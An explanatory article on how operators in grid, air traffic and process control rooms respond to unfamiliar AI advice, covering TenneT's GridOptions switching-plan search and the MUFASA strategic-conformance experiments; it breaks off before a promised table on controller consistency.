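# How unfamiliar AI advice changes human decisions in operational control

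## Control rooms, familiar practice and unfamiliar advice

Operational control is the work of keeping a large technical system running safely from minute to minute. The people who do this work are called operators. Grid operators direct the flow of electricity, air traffic controllers direct aircraft, and plant operators run chemical and other industrial processes. Software has long supplied them with alarms, forecasts and simulations. Some newer software also recommends actions or plans, which the operator may accept, change or reject. In air traffic control, these recommendations are called advisories. A recommendation can be sound even if an experienced operator would never have thought of it. The operator then has to decide, often quickly, whether to leave a way of working that has served well so far.

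### What operators do

A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment without overloading any of its lines. PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026) describes the system operators who do this for more than 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, D.C. They tell power producers to raise or lower output, hold the frequency at 60 hertz and watch more than 88,000 miles of transmission lines for overloads. They also prepare for failures. The standard tool is N-1 analysis, which checks whether the grid would stay within its limits if any single element failed.

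*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes what operators at the French grid company RTE can do when a line comes close to its limit. They can change the topology, meaning the way lines and busbars connect, so that power takes another route. They can also change some production, cut consumption by a few percent or draw on batteries. They mostly look for a remedy by hand, starting from experience, and then test it in a simulator.

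One air traffic controller is responsible for each sector, or block of airspace. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed two UK operations rooms and talked with 12 controllers. A controller's first duty is to maintain separation, the minimum distance or time between aircraft. Once separation is safe, controllers try to give few instructions and get aircraft through quickly. Before an aircraft crosses into the next sector, the two controllers agree on its heading and flight level on arrival. Handing it over in any other way counts as bad controlling.

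*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) explains that the operator of a process plant works between two automatic systems. One regulates temperatures, pressures and flows during normal operation. The other, an independent safety system, shuts equipment down when a hazard threatens. Neither necessarily works out the best response to a failed pump or a deteriorating heat exchanger, so the operator has to read the alarms, find the cause and act before a shutdown. In one scenario in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the automatic pressure control on a tank fails, and the operator has to adjust the nitrogen inflow by hand. In a harder one, adjusting the cooling water does not help, so the operator calls the supervisor, and the control room keeps the reactor's temperature in check while a field operator goes out to the equipment.

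### Why operators keep to procedure and habit

Operators rely on familiar practice partly because their time to decide is limited. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If the load on a line must fall by 15:00 and a generator needs two hours to start, the operator has to order the start by 13:00. A switching action that takes ten minutes can wait until 14:50. Experienced operators meet such deadlines largely by recognising situations. Marot and colleagues contrast this fast intuition with the slow, deliberate reasoning that new operators depend on, which can fail to produce a good decision in time. But expertise also brings overconfidence, and an expert may overlook an unusual detail that needed closer attention.

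Colleagues also need to know what to expect from one another. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) reports from later fieldwork that controllers take shortcuts with experienced colleagues whose style they know well, leaving parts of the handover unspoken. This moves aircraft through faster and saves fuel. With a newcomer, they become more cautious and formal. An unexpected action reduces that shared understanding, because somebody in the next sector has to work out what it means. Grid operators have a similar problem, since several of them act on the same interconnected network.

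Training builds on this local knowledge. UK controllers qualify for particular sectors and must control for at least 14 hours a month to keep the qualification. A grid operator can take months to learn a different system, and PJM's operators train for eight weeks every year.

Operators also have to account for their decisions. *Transmission Operations*, a standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires a real-time assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes. When the grid exceeds an operating limit, the transmission operator must start its operating plan, and dated logs and voice recordings serve as evidence that it did. Air traffic rules leave more to the individual. *Chapter 1. General* (2025), which opens the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order for controllers, tells them to use their best judgment in situations the order does not cover.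 An older edition puts separation and safety alerts first, and adds that no standard list of priorities could fit every situation. But even where the rules allow judgment, an operator who has done the usual thing can readily explain it afterwards, while one who followed a surprising recommendation has to explain a plan that somebody else's software produced.

### Advice and automatic control

Advice leaves the decision with a person. Automation, in the definition used in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), means that a device or system independently performs a function that a human used to perform. Many systems fall in between. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts AI into four levels:

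| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Assists a person who decides |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

Recommendations belong to Level 1. For air traffic control, Procter and Rouncefield describe two possible arrangements that look similar. In one, the controller runs the sector and the software suggests actions. In the other, the software runs the sector and the controller steps in when a proposed action seems wrong. If the controller does nothing, the recommendation lapses in the first arrangement but goes ahead in the second.

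A system's instructions can be called "advisories" yet leave the person at the controls almost no room to weigh them. Airliners, for example, carry a collision-avoidance system that issues "resolution advisories", which tell pilots to climb or descend. According to the FAA's *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022), these come between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach. If the system then strengthens or reverses the instruction, the expected response time is 2.5 seconds, according to the FAA's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022). The UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow the advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the aircraft leaves its clearance to comply, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre.

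Most recommendations in control rooms allow more time than that. Air traffic control supervisors plan changes to sector boundaries up to an hour or two ahead, but have only minutes when a colleague falls ill or a neighbouring sector overloads. With an hour, an operator can simulate an unfamiliar plan and call the people it affects. With a few minutes, the operator may have time for one quick check. When only seconds remain, the people who wrote the rule and trained the crew must already have weighed the options.

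### Four ways in which advice can be unfamiliar

An unfamiliar strategy is a recommended way of solving a problem that differs from what the operator does, what the group does, what the procedure prescribes or what anybody has tried.

Suppose a controller usually separates two converging aircraft by turning one of them, and the software recommends a climb. Colleagues may choose climbs every day, so the advice may depart only from this controller's habit. Researchers use the term "strategic conformance" for how closely a machine's way of solving a problem matches the individual operator's.

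Groups of controllers have habits too. UK controllers work in watches, teams that share the same shift pattern, and one controller told Procter and Rouncefield that "different watches use things in different ways". Software that learned from one watch's traffic might recommend a flight level that another watch seldom uses for handovers. A controller who likes this advice may still hesitate, because the colleague in the next sector will not be expecting it.

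When AI advice conflicts with written procedure, a controller may lack the authority to follow it. The FAA requires a letter of agreement between US air traffic facilities that apply a procedure jointly. If the letter sets the altitude at which arrivals cross the boundary and the software recommends a different one, one controller's judgment that the recommendation is good is not enough to authorize the change.

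Finally, grid software might propose switching actions at several substations in a combination that no operator on that grid has ever used. Each action may be routine and the combination may break no rule, but nobody has seen how it turns out. Such proposals are likely to become more common. Marot and colleagues expect the energy transition to make some of the usual remedies fail, and they want operators to use at least twice as much of the grid's flexibility, in more varied ways. One tool of this kind, GridOptions, is already in use. It sets out evidence for and against several options, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room.

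A recommendation can be unfamiliar in several of these ways at once, and addressing one does little for the others. Practice can make climbs familiar to a controller, but it does not authorize the controller to depart from a letter of agreement. Permission to depart from a procedure is not evidence that an untried switching plan will work.

### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Whatever makes it unfamiliar, a recommendation can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject it.

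| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Good advice used | Underreliance: good advice lost |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance: bad advice carried out | Bad advice stopped |

An acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that operators accept, whether the recommendations are right or wrong. Imagine two control rooms that each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Operators in the first room accept the 80 right ones and reject the 20 wrong ones. Operators in the second accept only 60 of the right ones and all 20 wrong ones. Both rooms have an acceptance rate of 80%, but operators in the first make no mistakes about the advice, while those in the second make 40.

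Even the full table cannot say whether the advice improved anything. For that one also needs to know what the operator would have done without it. If operators in the first room had already planned 78 of the 80 right actions, the software improved two decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and about half of them took the person's first decision into account with a pair of measures:

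- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which the person starts out wrong and the advice is right. It is the share of these in which the person changes to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases in which the person starts out right and the advice is wrong. It is the share of these in which the person holds firm.

These measures are hard to apply in a control room. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, and most had participants commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A working operator has little reason to write down a plan before looking at the screen. The right answer is also less clear-cut on a grid than in a quiz, since two different topologies may both relieve the same line, and an operator who rejects one for the other loses nothing. Nobody carries out a rejected action, so its result has to come from a simulation.

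Vyas and Mercangöz similarly argue that the value of software that screens recommendations depends on what then happens in the plant, and can't be judged from the share of proposals it lets through. They ran 20 fault scenarios on a simulated plant, with language models proposing the actions and no human operator. With the smallest model, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios when nothing screened the proposals and in 7 when fixed rule-based checks did. When a language model screened them instead, it rejected some proposals, but the plant stopped in 15 scenarios.

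### What the usual measures record

Experiments with operators report some mixture of seven measures.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Whether the operator carries out a recommendation | Whether the recommendation was good, and whether the operator would have done the same anyway |
| Agreement rating | How far the operator agrees with it, on a scale | What the operator would do with live traffic or a loaded line |
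| Response time | The time from the recommendation's appearance to the decision | Whether a fast answer reflects understanding or a lack of checking |
| Workload | Mental effort, often by the operator's own rating | Whether the task became easier or the operator stopped checking |
| Trust | An attitude towards the system, usually from a questionnaire | What the operator does with a particular recommendation |
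| Reliance | What the operator does with advice over many decisions | Overreliance and underreliance, unless the researcher separates right advice from wrong |
| System performance | Results such as overloads, lost separation, plant stops, delay or cost | How much of the result came from the decision |

Trust and reliance are the terms people most often confuse. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without having assessed its advice, while someone else may distrust a system but have to rely on it. The first case matters for unfamiliar advice because a system that mostly repeats what operators already do could score well on a trust questionnaire without teaching them anything. Stated intentions are also weaker evidence than behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares two decision-support interfaces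 for industrial tasks, reports participants' stated willingness to use the system for later decisions ("intended reliance") separately from their acceptance of actual recommendations.

A single trust score, averaged over a whole session, also hides how controllers' trust changes from one situation to the next. One controller told Procter and Rouncefield that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding those out. Another considered 90% of a tool's output "spot on" and had learned where to be careful with the rest.

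System performance comes closest to what the public cares about, but it is an unreliable measure of how good any one decision was. In four of the simulated plant's scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single supervisory action that would have saved the run, so an operator could have made the best possible choice and still lost the plant. Conversely, a switching plan that leaves a grid unable to survive the loss of a line will look good on any day when no line fails.

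## How software finds strategies that grid operators do not use

GridOptions, the decision-support tool already in use in a transmission control room, builds its plans from switching actions that every grid operator knows. The plans can still be new to operators because the tool searches far more combinations of these actions than anyone could try by hand. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, developed the tool under a programme called Control Room of the Future.

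### Congestion, and how switching relieves it

A grid is congested when a line or transformer would have to carry more power than its limit allows, either now or if another element failed. The GridOptions tool covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where congestion is increasing. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* (2024) that cheap land has attracted many solar parks to this area, which has little transport capacity, so operators face unfamiliar flow patterns.

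A common remedy is redispatch, in which the grid operator pays some producers to lower their output and makes up the difference elsewhere. According to *Which Model Belongs in the Loop?* (2026), redispatch added 5.4 billion euros to electricity costs in the European Union in 2025. It is also slow, because the operator has to negotiate with outside companies. Switching costs little and uses equipment the grid already has.

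The switching happens at substations, where lines, generators and consumers meet. In the simplest case, everything at a substation connects to one of two long conductors, called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins the two. The substation acts as one electrical junction when the coupler is closed and as two when it is open. Power divides among paths according to their impedance (roughly, how strongly each path resists the flow), so splitting a junction changes the load on the lines around it.

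Suppose two solar parks, producing 80 and 70 megawatts, feed a substation from which lines A and B run to the same city. Line A has half the impedance of line B, so when the coupler between the substation's two busbars is closed, line A carries 100 megawatts and line B carries 50. If each line can carry at most 90 megawatts, line A is overloaded. The operator can fix this by connecting the larger park and line A to one busbar and the smaller park and line B to the other, then opening the coupler. Line A then carries 80 megawatts and line B carries 70, and neither park has to reduce its output. But the larger park now depends on line A alone, so if that line fails, the park can no longer deliver power to the city.

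Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed TenneT operators for two half-shifts and describes how they dealt with an overloaded line. The load rose to 110% of the line's limit and then to 120%, although the forecast had shown no congestion. The senior operator found two possible reroutings on the map and tested them in a simulator, but neither solved the problem. The operator then isolated a section of the grid, which temporarily gave up N-1 security, and arranged redispatch as the lasting remedy. Operators may be able to consider only two reroutings in an emergency, which is a tiny fraction of what the grid equipment makes possible.

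### The size of the search

GridOptions controls nine substations and may have at most three couplers open at once. Suppose that each substation has one coupler, which is either open or closed. The number of possible patterns is then:

| Couplers open | Patterns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 36 |
| 3 | 84 |
| **Total** | **130** |

Of these 130 patterns, 120 combine two or three open couplers. Such combinations are harder to search by hand, according to *Network Topology Optimisation*, a project by NESO, Britain's national energy system operator.

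TenneT uses "strategy" to mean a choice of topology for each hour of the day. If operators can choose any of 130 topologies each hour, regardless of the previous one, there are 130²⁴ possible strategies, or about 5 × 10⁵⁰.

This simplified count is far too low. Operators also choose which lines connect to which busbar, so one open coupler can correspond to many topologies. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) studied one day on part of TenneT's grid, also with at most three splits at a time. Between 19,590 and 39,180 topologies were available in each hour. Even the lower figure allows more than 10¹⁰³ strategies for the day.

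The strategies don't have to be examined one by one. The load on a line at 15:00 depends on the topology and the power entering and leaving the grid at that moment, not on how the substations were connected in the morning. In the simplified count, 130 topologies in each of 24 hours need only 3,120 sets of load calculations, each covering normal operation and every possible single failure. With those results, it is much easier to combine good hourly topologies into a good strategy for the day.

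### How GridOptions searches

The search is meant to run the evening before, when operators check the next day's grid against forecasts of production and consumption and can wait about an hour for an answer.

The software first discards topologies that would leave the grid fragile. Every busbar at a split substation must keep at least two lines or transformers, and no single failure may cut off part of the network. The split in the solar-park example fails both tests. For the remaining topologies, the software calculates how heavily each line would be loaded in each hour. A full AC load flow would take too long, so GridOptions uses the DC approximation, which treats voltages as uniform and lines as lossless. It also saves time by calculating how a failure or a split shifts the existing flows instead of solving the whole grid again.

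The software next selects topologies that remain usable for many hours. For each hour, it considers only those that stay within the security limits, and it counts how many consecutive hours each one remains usable. It selects the longest-lasting topology first. It then finds the hour with the fewest selected topologies and adds the longest-lasting one that covers that hour, repeating this until every hour has enough. The developers call this method "Tetris selection". It favours plans that operators can set up and leave alone. A topology that works very well for a single hour will probably not be selected unless that hour has few alternatives.

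To combine the hours, the software builds a network with a point for each remaining topology in each hour. A strategy is a route through this network from the first hour to the last, and each step along the route has a cost. Five objectives determine the cost:

- the line loading in normal operation;
- the line loading after the worst single failure;
- the number of times at which operators have to switch;
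- the number of open couplers;
- the amount of switching needed to get from one topology to the next.

The software multiplies each objective by a weight, adds up the results and finds the route with the lowest total using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. Because there is no agreed way to weigh an extra switching action against line loading, the software draws many sets of weights at random and solves the problem for each. If nearly all the weight falls on switching, the resulting plan hardly changes during the day. If it falls on loading, the plan switches whenever another topology would relieve the lines. The software also adds every topology that could stay in place all day.

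This produces too many strategies for anyone to read, and many are close variants. GridOptions groups them by the substations they use, since most of the list could otherwise be small variations on one idea. From each group it takes the best strategy on each objective, the best on average and a few that need the least frequent switching. There are usually four or five groups, which leaves 20 to 30 strategies for the day.

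Finally, the software runs a full AC load flow and N-1 analysis of these strategies in PowerFactory, the simulator operators already use. A dashboard shows the highest loading in each hour, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers, and marks values above the warning thresholds in yellow and red. Operators can look up the results for each possible failure and see which switches would move. The default plan keeps every coupler closed, and operators prefer it whenever it is feasible.

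The last step can reveal that a plan looked safe only because of the DC approximation, but it cannot recover a good plan that the approximation wrongly ruled out. It also cannot reveal errors in the forecast, because both calculations use the same predicted production and consumption.

This procedure searches every permitted topology, including those that nobody has had a reason to try. Its weights are random, and it does not imitate operators or learn from their past decisions.

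### What the strategies achieved

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies, involving few substations and few switching times, could often lower the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. In one example, keeping all couplers closed would have broken the N-1 limits for a significant part of the day. Switching two substations in the morning relieved the congestion for several of those hours, and the alternative plan on the dashboard left an overload in only one hour.

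They also found a significant improvement over the strategies that operators often consider. This comparison matters most for unfamiliar advice, but they published no figures for it and left the analysis of a large set of congested days to a later article. Their results are calculations of what the plans could do, and they did not report how often operators carried out a plan or how much power the lines then carried.

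*Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2025) used historical TenneT data to compare its software with three "expert strategies", which give some idea of what the operators' own strategies looked like. One changes a single substation to redirect power, one disables a particular line, and one does both. Each stays in place all day, so although these strategies often work well, they cannot adapt when the flows change.

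### From new plans every day to a fixed shortlist

GridOptions could in principle have given operators a new set of strategies every evening. TenneT decided against this in the first deployment, partly because the full search took too long and partly because of cognitive overload. Viebahn and colleagues write that "each unfamiliar strategy needs to be thoroughly understood before it can be applied". With 20 to 30 new strategies a day, operators would have had to do most of that work in a single evening, for strategies that might not be available the next day.

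TenneT therefore gave its operators a fixed shortlist of strategies. The developers run the search separately on a large set of past days, look for strategies that would have helped, and evaluate new candidates with the operators before changing the list. They suggest doing this about once a month. Every evening, the software tests the listed strategies against the next day's forecast, using the full AC analysis, and displays the results, so the operators get new calculations about strategies they already know.

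The shortlist lets operators study a new plan at a review, where there is time for questions, instead of on a busy evening. However, the best plan for tomorrow may not be on the list. Viebahn and colleagues do not estimate how much relief is lost as a result, so it is hard to judge whether a month is the right interval.

Faster calculations would remove only one of the two reasons for the list. *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (IT Brief UK, April 2026) reported that a new in-house platform had made TenneT's standard security calculations at least ten times faster. If GridOptions sped up as much, a new search every evening might become practical, but operators would still need time to understand the results.

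The developers also worked with operators throughout the design. Earlier software had warned operators where congestion would arise, and the developers did not assume that people used to such warnings would also trust software that proposed solutions. By late 2025 the tool was still at an early stage. Koster found that operators compared its options with their own judgement but could not enter their own ideas for it to test or improve.

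### What the operators thought of it

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. They answered a questionnaire on trust and acceptance and worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Three of them then did a few broader tasks in a second session and rated workload and usability.

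| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |

No operator failed a task. Four had no difficulty, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The trust score was more moderate. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but positive about what the tools might contribute.

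The usability and workload scores deserve less weight. The researchers chose two of the three operators for their especially strong performance in the first session, and added a weaker performer for comparison. A workload score of zero probably reflects the calm conditions as well as the tool, and the researchers note that a more stressful situation could give a different result.

Operators in the study could navigate the tool and read its results. But no test included a poor recommendation, so the study did not establish whether they would notice a bad strategy on the list. The designers expect that offering several options will reduce both overreliance and underreliance, but this study could not measure either.

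Operators sometimes skipped the drawings of the switching actions because they already knew the actions, a small observation that fits the reasoning behind the shortlist. They can work faster with a plan they know that well, but they may also look at it less closely.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Other methods use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions in a simulated grid and receives a score after each one. The score might be lower when lines are overloaded, for example. Over many attempts, the agent learns to choose actions that lead to high scores. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes how the French grid company RTE and its partners encouraged this research with a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network.

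*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent that won the 2022 competition. The researchers adapted it from AlphaZero, a program known for mastering chess and Go. During training, the agent explores a tree of possible switching actions and their consequences, and a neural network learns which branches are worth exploring. The simulated grid had 118 substations and 72,958 possible switching actions, but the researchers kept only the 2,000 that a preliminary search chose most often. They then compared methods over 520 simulated weeks with random line failures, measuring how much of the time each one kept the grid running. Some methods also used redispatch and curtailment, which limits the output of wind and solar plants.

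| Method | Time the grid kept running | Average redispatch and curtailment |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 19.2% | None |
| Redispatch and curtailment only | 74.5% | 989 MW |
| Switching with the best immediate result | 61.1% | None |
| Switching from the agent's 25 preferred actions | 65.3% | None |
| Agent's switching with redispatch and curtailment | 82.1% | 396 MW |

The combined method kept the grid running for longer and needed 60% less redispatch and curtailment. Two other methods used only switching. One tried all 2,000 actions and took whichever left the least congestion at that moment. The other applied the same rule to only 25 actions that the agent had suggested, and it did better. Dorfer and colleagues conclude that some actions affect later ones in ways that a comparison of immediate results misses. An operator who tested such an action against the current state of the grid might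 reasonably think it second-best.

Planning ahead also makes the result depend on the forecast. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) had the agent plan for one forecast, then raised or lowered all wind output by 10%, or raised it by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25% in the other. More than 75% of the switching actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share made it much worse, causing overloads that they call potentially disastrous. Real forecast errors can be less regular than these. In the emergency that Koster observed, a facility that had declared no production was producing 70 megawatts, which caused the problem.

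El Manyari and colleagues studied a problem closer to TenneT's. They trained agents on 50 historical days and tested them on 31 other days from the same period and 181 later ones. They counted a day as solved if at least one plan kept the grid within its N-1 limits. The agents solved all 31 days from the same period and more than 75% of the later ones, which was better than the operators' fixed strategies. Their best plans averaged fewer than two topology changes a day, so the improvement did not depend on constant switching. Producing a day's plans took four to seven minutes. But the test used only the DC approximation, no operator took part, and the agents performed worse on the later days, which differed more from the training days.

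An agent's first choice may not be the only good one. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) trained a network to copy a simple program that simulates every action and takes the one with the lowest peak loading. They showed the network how well every action had done, not just which one was best. The network performed 17% better than the program it had learned from. When several actions are nearly equally good, an operator who chooses a more familiar one over the top suggestion may lose very little.

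These agents remain further from daily use than GridOptions. Artelys, a French software company that helped develop GridOptions, presented *Trusted-AI tools to support operators in the Energy Transition* (2026) at a seminar in January 2026. The company named data as a main obstacle, both for training and validating the models and for running them in operation. NESO found that topology software in general was used only in test environments or for limited control-room support, and that its interfaces were often too basic for a control room.

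### Searches that leave less out

GridOptions samples its weights at random, so it may miss good strategies. Groeneveld and colleagues removed this source of error for a slightly simpler version of the problem. Their method divides the day into blocks of hours with the same topology and limits splits and switching, which leaves few enough combinations to check them all. It then keeps every plan for which no other plan is at least as good on all four objectives and better on at least one. This took less than three minutes once the load flows were ready.

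They tested it on one very congested day. With all couplers closed, as operators prefer, the worst N-1 loading was at or above 100% in every hour and reached 144%, so any plan that avoided overloads had to depart from that configuration all day. The best plan reduced the worst loading to about 80%, using up to three splits at a time and five topology changes. Other plans stayed below 100% with a single change. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines promising plans, found no plan below 100% in any of its 30-minute runs.

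The full search found 163,807,652 unbeaten plans but only 83 combinations of scores. Millions of switching plans can therefore score equally well, which leaves room to choose the one that operators understand best. These results cover only one day and use a fixed forecast and the DC approximation. The researchers did not compare their method directly with GridOptions.

A similar tool, ToOp, is now in trials at the grid companies 50Hertz in Germany and Elia in Belgium. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a search that evaluates tens of thousands of topologies per second on graphics processors, keeps a varied set of good ones and checks a selection with full AC load flows. *Which Model Belongs in the Loop?* notes that this variety can partly make up for errors in the fast calculations, but is not guaranteed to.

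Planners in Germany spend about 45 minutes looking for switching measures by hand, and those in Belgium try to finish in under 30. To fit ToOp into these schedules, Westerbeck and colleagues limited it to 15 minutes. That leaves Belgian planners at most another 15 minutes to understand the proposals, choose one and run any studies of short circuits and dynamic stability, which ToOp does not cover.

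## Why controllers reject advice that differs from their own method

An air traffic controller may have to answer a recommendation within seconds, while a grid planner with 15 minutes to judge an unfamiliar switching plan has time for at least some further checks. The controller also often has a workable solution in mind already. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and their partners used this situation to test whether controllers reject workable advice because it differs from what they would have done.

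### One conflict, many solutions

Two aircraft are in conflict when they are on course to pass too close to each other. At cruising height, that usually means less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet vertically. Suppose two airliners at the same height each fly 8 nautical miles a minute. Their tracks cross at a right angle, and both will reach the crossing in ten minutes. To keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart, the controller has to make one arrive about 53 seconds after the other, or change the height of one.

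The controller can turn either aircraft left or right, speed it up or slow it down, or make it climb or descend. That gives twelve simple options, before combinations, and several will usually work, but some are more convenient than others. Slowing one airliner by about 40 knots straight away would be enough, but aircraft at cruising height have little room to change speed, so controllers there seldom use this option. Turning one aircraft behind the other takes a single instruction and little monitoring afterwards, while turning it ahead is riskier and needs more calculation.

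*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) reviews research suggesting that controllers seldom compare all the possible solutions to a conflict. They recognise the type of conflict and take the first workable solution that comes to mind, so controllers with different training and experience can choose different solutions. Software that looks for the shortest route may choose yet another. According to Westin, low acceptance by controllers has already blocked several attempts to introduce advanced conflict-resolution tools, and mismatches between the software's solution and the controller's are one suspected cause.

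Strategic conformance is the match between the software's method and the operator's. It covers both the solution, such as turning a particular aircraft to the right, and the reasoning behind it. Controllers see the solution but usually have to guess at the reasoning, so in practice the apparent match is what matters. Software that reproduced a controller's mistakes would conform very well, so conformance does not measure quality.

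### How the MUFASA experiment worked

Earlier projects had built software that solved conflicts roughly as controllers do, but they could not guarantee that its solutions matched those of the particular controller using it. The European research project MUFASA avoided this problem by using no conflict-solving software. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) is an early account of the project's experiment, and Westin's thesis describes it in full. Sixteen professional controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Three were still finishing on-the-job training, and the group averaged only 2.5 years of experience.

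In the first week, the controllers solved conflicts without advice. They worked through four traffic scenarios, four times each. The researchers rotated the map and renamed the waypoints so the controllers wouldn't notice the repeats. Every scenario lasted two minutes and contained one planned conflict among other traffic. The simulation ran at four times normal speed. All aircraft stayed at the same height, so controllers could resolve conflicts only by changing an aircraft's heading or speed. When a controller selected an aircraft, a coloured ring around it marked the headings that would lead to a conflict.

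The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recorded solutions into recommendations. For each controller, they prepared some that repeated the controller's own solution and others that came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict differently. For example, if a controller had turned aircraft B to the right, the colleague's solution might be to slow aircraft A.

In the final week, the same controllers faced the same conflicts again, this time with what they believed was automated advice. A suggested turn or speed appeared on the ring with a beep, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the suggestions were the controller's own solutions and half were a colleague's. The researchers told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. After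 each scenario, the controllers rated their agreement with the advice from 1 to 100. In interviews afterwards, they said they had not recognised their own solutions.

The researchers also varied what happened when a controller did not answer. In some runs the recommendation lapsed, and in others the software carried it out. The variation made no detectable difference, probably because controllers nearly always answered in time, so Westin combined the results, which cover 512 recommendations, or 32 for each controller.

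| Measure | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them about a second faster. The differences in acceptance, agreement and overall response time were each statistically significant (p < 0.01). Traffic ran at four times normal speed, so one second of response time was equivalent to four seconds of traffic movement.

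Acceptance depended almost as much on how busy the traffic was as on whether the advice matched the controller's own method. Controllers accepted 74.6% of recommendations in the busy scenarios and 57.0% in the quiet ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. The agreement ratings fit this explanation. The gap between ratings of a controller's own solutions and a colleague's was 0.61 standard deviations in quiet traffic and 0.33 in busy traffic, though the difference between the two gaps was not quite statistically significant. The busy and quiet scenarios also contained different conflicts, so workload may not fully explain the difference in acceptance.

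### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The most surprising result was that controllers rejected about a quarter of the solutions that they had produced themselves a few weeks earlier. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a description of the follow-up project, reports 61 rejections out of 256 (23.8%). Westin's later thesis gives 64 (25%), which agrees with its total of 337 accepted recommendations. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

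Controllers rejected 111 of their colleagues' solutions, but unfamiliarity may not explain all of these rejections, because by the thesis's figures they also rejected 64 of their own solutions when these were replayed. If they would have rejected 64 of their colleagues' solutions anyway, unfamiliarity accounts for the other 47, which is less than half.

Controllers took longer to reject a colleague's solution than to reject their own. Westin had expected them to reject a colleague's solution quickly because they would see at once that it was not theirs. They may have given the unfamiliar solution some thought before turning it down. Westin offers another possible explanation: some of the controllers' own solutions no longer matched what they wanted to do. A controller might have tried something in the first week, disliked the result and remembered it as a bad idea.

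Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, investigated three possible reasons for the rejections: controllers might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, they might distrust advice from a machine, or they might not have understood the display. The 14 participants came from three Swedish control centres. Nine trainees about to start on-the-job training took part in the study of the display, and five experienced controllers took part in the study of the advice's source. A technical fault lost some of one experienced controller's data, leaving four with complete results. All 14 participants contributed to the study of consistency.

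Like the original experiment, the follow-up recorded solutions and returned them as advice, but its simulation ran at twice normal speed instead of four times, and participants had 30 seconds to answer. In the one planned conflict, two aircraft approached at a right angle with the same speed and distance to go. The advice followed each participant's usual pattern over four attempts, whereas the original experiment mixed exact replays with such patterns.

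### How consistent controllers are

Westin also used the solutions that the 16 Irish controllers had produced by hand in the first week to check whether each controller solved the same conflict the same way each time. Each conflict had come up four times, and Westin called a controller consistent if at least three of the four solutions matched. The table shows how many of the 16 were consistent.

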